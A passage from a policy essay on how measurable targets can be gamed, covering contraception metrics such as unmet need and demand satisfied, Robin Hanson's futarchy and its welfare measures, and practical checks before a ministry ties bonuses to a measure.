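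A related measure, *demand satisfied*, is more dangerous as a target. It divides the share of women using contraception by the sum of that share and the share with an unmet need. C-Fam, which opposes many family planning programs, correctly objects in *Creeping toward quotas* that contraceptive use appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If 10 percent of women use contraception and another 10 percent have an unmet need, the score is 50 percent. By getting another 20 percent of women who don't want to avoid pregnancy to start using contraception, a government can raise the score to 75 percent (30 ÷ 40) without helping anyone with an unmet need.

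Forced sterilization would give a perfect result on both measures, zero unmet need and 100 percent of demand satisfied, because a sterilized woman counts as using contraception.

Newer measures capture more of what women want. In 2019 Corinne Rocca and colleagues published the Desire to Avoid Pregnancy scale, in which a woman responds to 14 statements about a possible pregnancy and gets a score from 0 to 4. The scale records mixed feelings that a yes-or-no question would miss, and women answer before a pregnancy, so a resulting birth can't affect their answers. The scale would be a poor policy target, because a government shouldn't try to raise or lower women's desire for children. It is more useful for checking whether women's lives turned out as they wished.

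Leigh Senderowicz proposed a measure of *contraceptive autonomy* in 2020. It is based on whether a woman had good information, a full range of methods and freedom from pressure, and it counts a free decision to use no contraception as a success. Forced sterilization would score very badly. But the measure requires long interviews, and a woman may not tell a government interviewer that a government nurse threatened her.

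### Futarchy

Most governments use a measure as one consideration among several. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government in which a measure would decide nearly everything. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

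The market would use *called-off bets*. Some traders bet on what welfare will be if the proposal passes, and others on what it will be if the proposal fails. If the price of a welfare bet is 84 with the proposal and 80 without it, the proposal becomes law. After the decision, the bets whose condition didn't come true are cancelled, and the rest settle years later, when statisticians have measured welfare.

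Hanson argues that governments often adopt bad policies even though some people know better, and that betting markets draw out this knowledge by paying anyone who corrects a wrong price. He cites cases where these markets outperformed racetrack experts, opinion polls and Hewlett-Packard's own sales forecasts. These are good reasons to trust a market's prediction of a number, but they don't show that the number is worth maximizing.

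Suppose the legislature gave the abortion rate a heavy negative weight in the welfare measure, and someone proposed ending conception. Honest, well-informed traders would predict a higher score, and the proposal would pass. Better forecasting makes this outcome more likely, because traders bet on the measure, whatever they think of the proposal.

Futarchy has some protection against policies that meet a target in unwanted ways. Hanson would have the legislature start with gross domestic product (GDP) as its measure and consider adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. A country without children would eventually have no economy, so a measure that included GDP far enough into the future would penalize a plan that led to this. A measure that covered only the first five years would miss most of the damage, and GDP per person might even rise while there were fewer children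 to support.

The legislature could also keep editing the measure, as it now amends laws. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson calls this the most conservative option because it leaves the choice of values with the legislature, which already makes it. But an amendment can come too late to stop a law that has already passed. He also sees a reason to limit how often the measure changes, since each version creates a new kind of bet that must stay in circulation until someone can settle it. Requiring a *clear* estimate protects against narrow or noisy results, but a plan that ended conception would probably win by a wide margin.

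The same post considers more radical ways to choose the measure. In one, which Hanson credits to the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, each citizen rates how well the past year went between 0 and 1, and national welfare is the sum of these ratings. A sum penalizes a world without people, which would score zero. But 10 million people at 0.3 would score higher than 3 million at 0.9, so a government might press women to have more children than they want. Using the average would remove that incentive, but it would give the government an incentive to get rid of unhappy citizens.

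Futarchy could still be useful in a weaker form. A ministry could use a betting market to forecast how a contraception program would affect unintended pregnancies, births and complaints of coercion, then leave the decision to a minister who can see all three forecasts.

### Checks before adopting a measure

A ministry can run four checks without any of the mathematics. The simplest is to ask a few people who had no part in choosing the measure to look for the easiest way to reach its best possible value, ignoring law and decency. For unmet need, they would quickly find forced sterilization. The ministry should then ask what stops its officials from doing a milder version, such as withholding benefits from women who refuse an implant. If the only thing stopping them is that nobody would want to, the measure isn't ready to be tied to bonuses or the threat of dismissal.

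Next, the ministry should write the measure as a fraction and check who belongs in the denominator, whether officials can add or remove people, and what the statistics office will report if the denominator is zero. Suppose a district has 100 unintended pregnancies among 1,000 women who want to avoid pregnancy. If an official adds 200 women who are not sexually active to the denominator, the rate falls from 100 to about 83 per 1,000, although the number of unintended pregnancies is the same. Publishing the numerator and denominator separately makes this easy to notice.

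The ministry should also pair the measure with a second one that gets worse when the abuse it fears occurs. In the example with three actions, unintended pregnancy had a cosine of −0.82 with women's intentions. Suppose an independent body counts cases of coercion, which rise by 10 for each unit of forced sterilization and do not change with the other actions. If the ministry subtracts twice this count from the improvement in unintended pregnancy, the combined measure has effects of (3, 0, −10) and a cosine of 0.98. If it subtracts only half the count, the cosine is still −0.66. Because the result depends so much on the weight, it is safer for serious abuses to let a single confirmed case disqualify a district from any bonus.

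*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of pay contracts for managers of car dealerships, found that firms base the main bonus on the best measure they have and use other measures to offset its distortions. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, add that managers can combine several measures using judgment rather than a formula. They also think that a measure imposed from outside may work less well than a cruder one that the people affected helped to develop. Midwives and patients would probably think of ways to abuse a measure that a government statistician would miss.

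The ministry should set a review date when it adopts the measure, and let the target lapse on that date unless someone makes the case for renewing it. The review will need evidence about the goal itself, so the ministry has to start collecting it on the first day. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* similarly advises medical researchers to keep counting cancer deaths even when a trial relies on an earlier sign. Evidence about the real outcome should count for more as it becomes more precise. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a rule under which the weight on the proxy shrinks toward zero as an experiment becomes large enough to detect effects on the outcome itself.

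The review should report on each of the supporters' goals separately. Then, if births have fallen along with abortions, coalition members who wanted more births can withdraw their support before the ministry expands the program.
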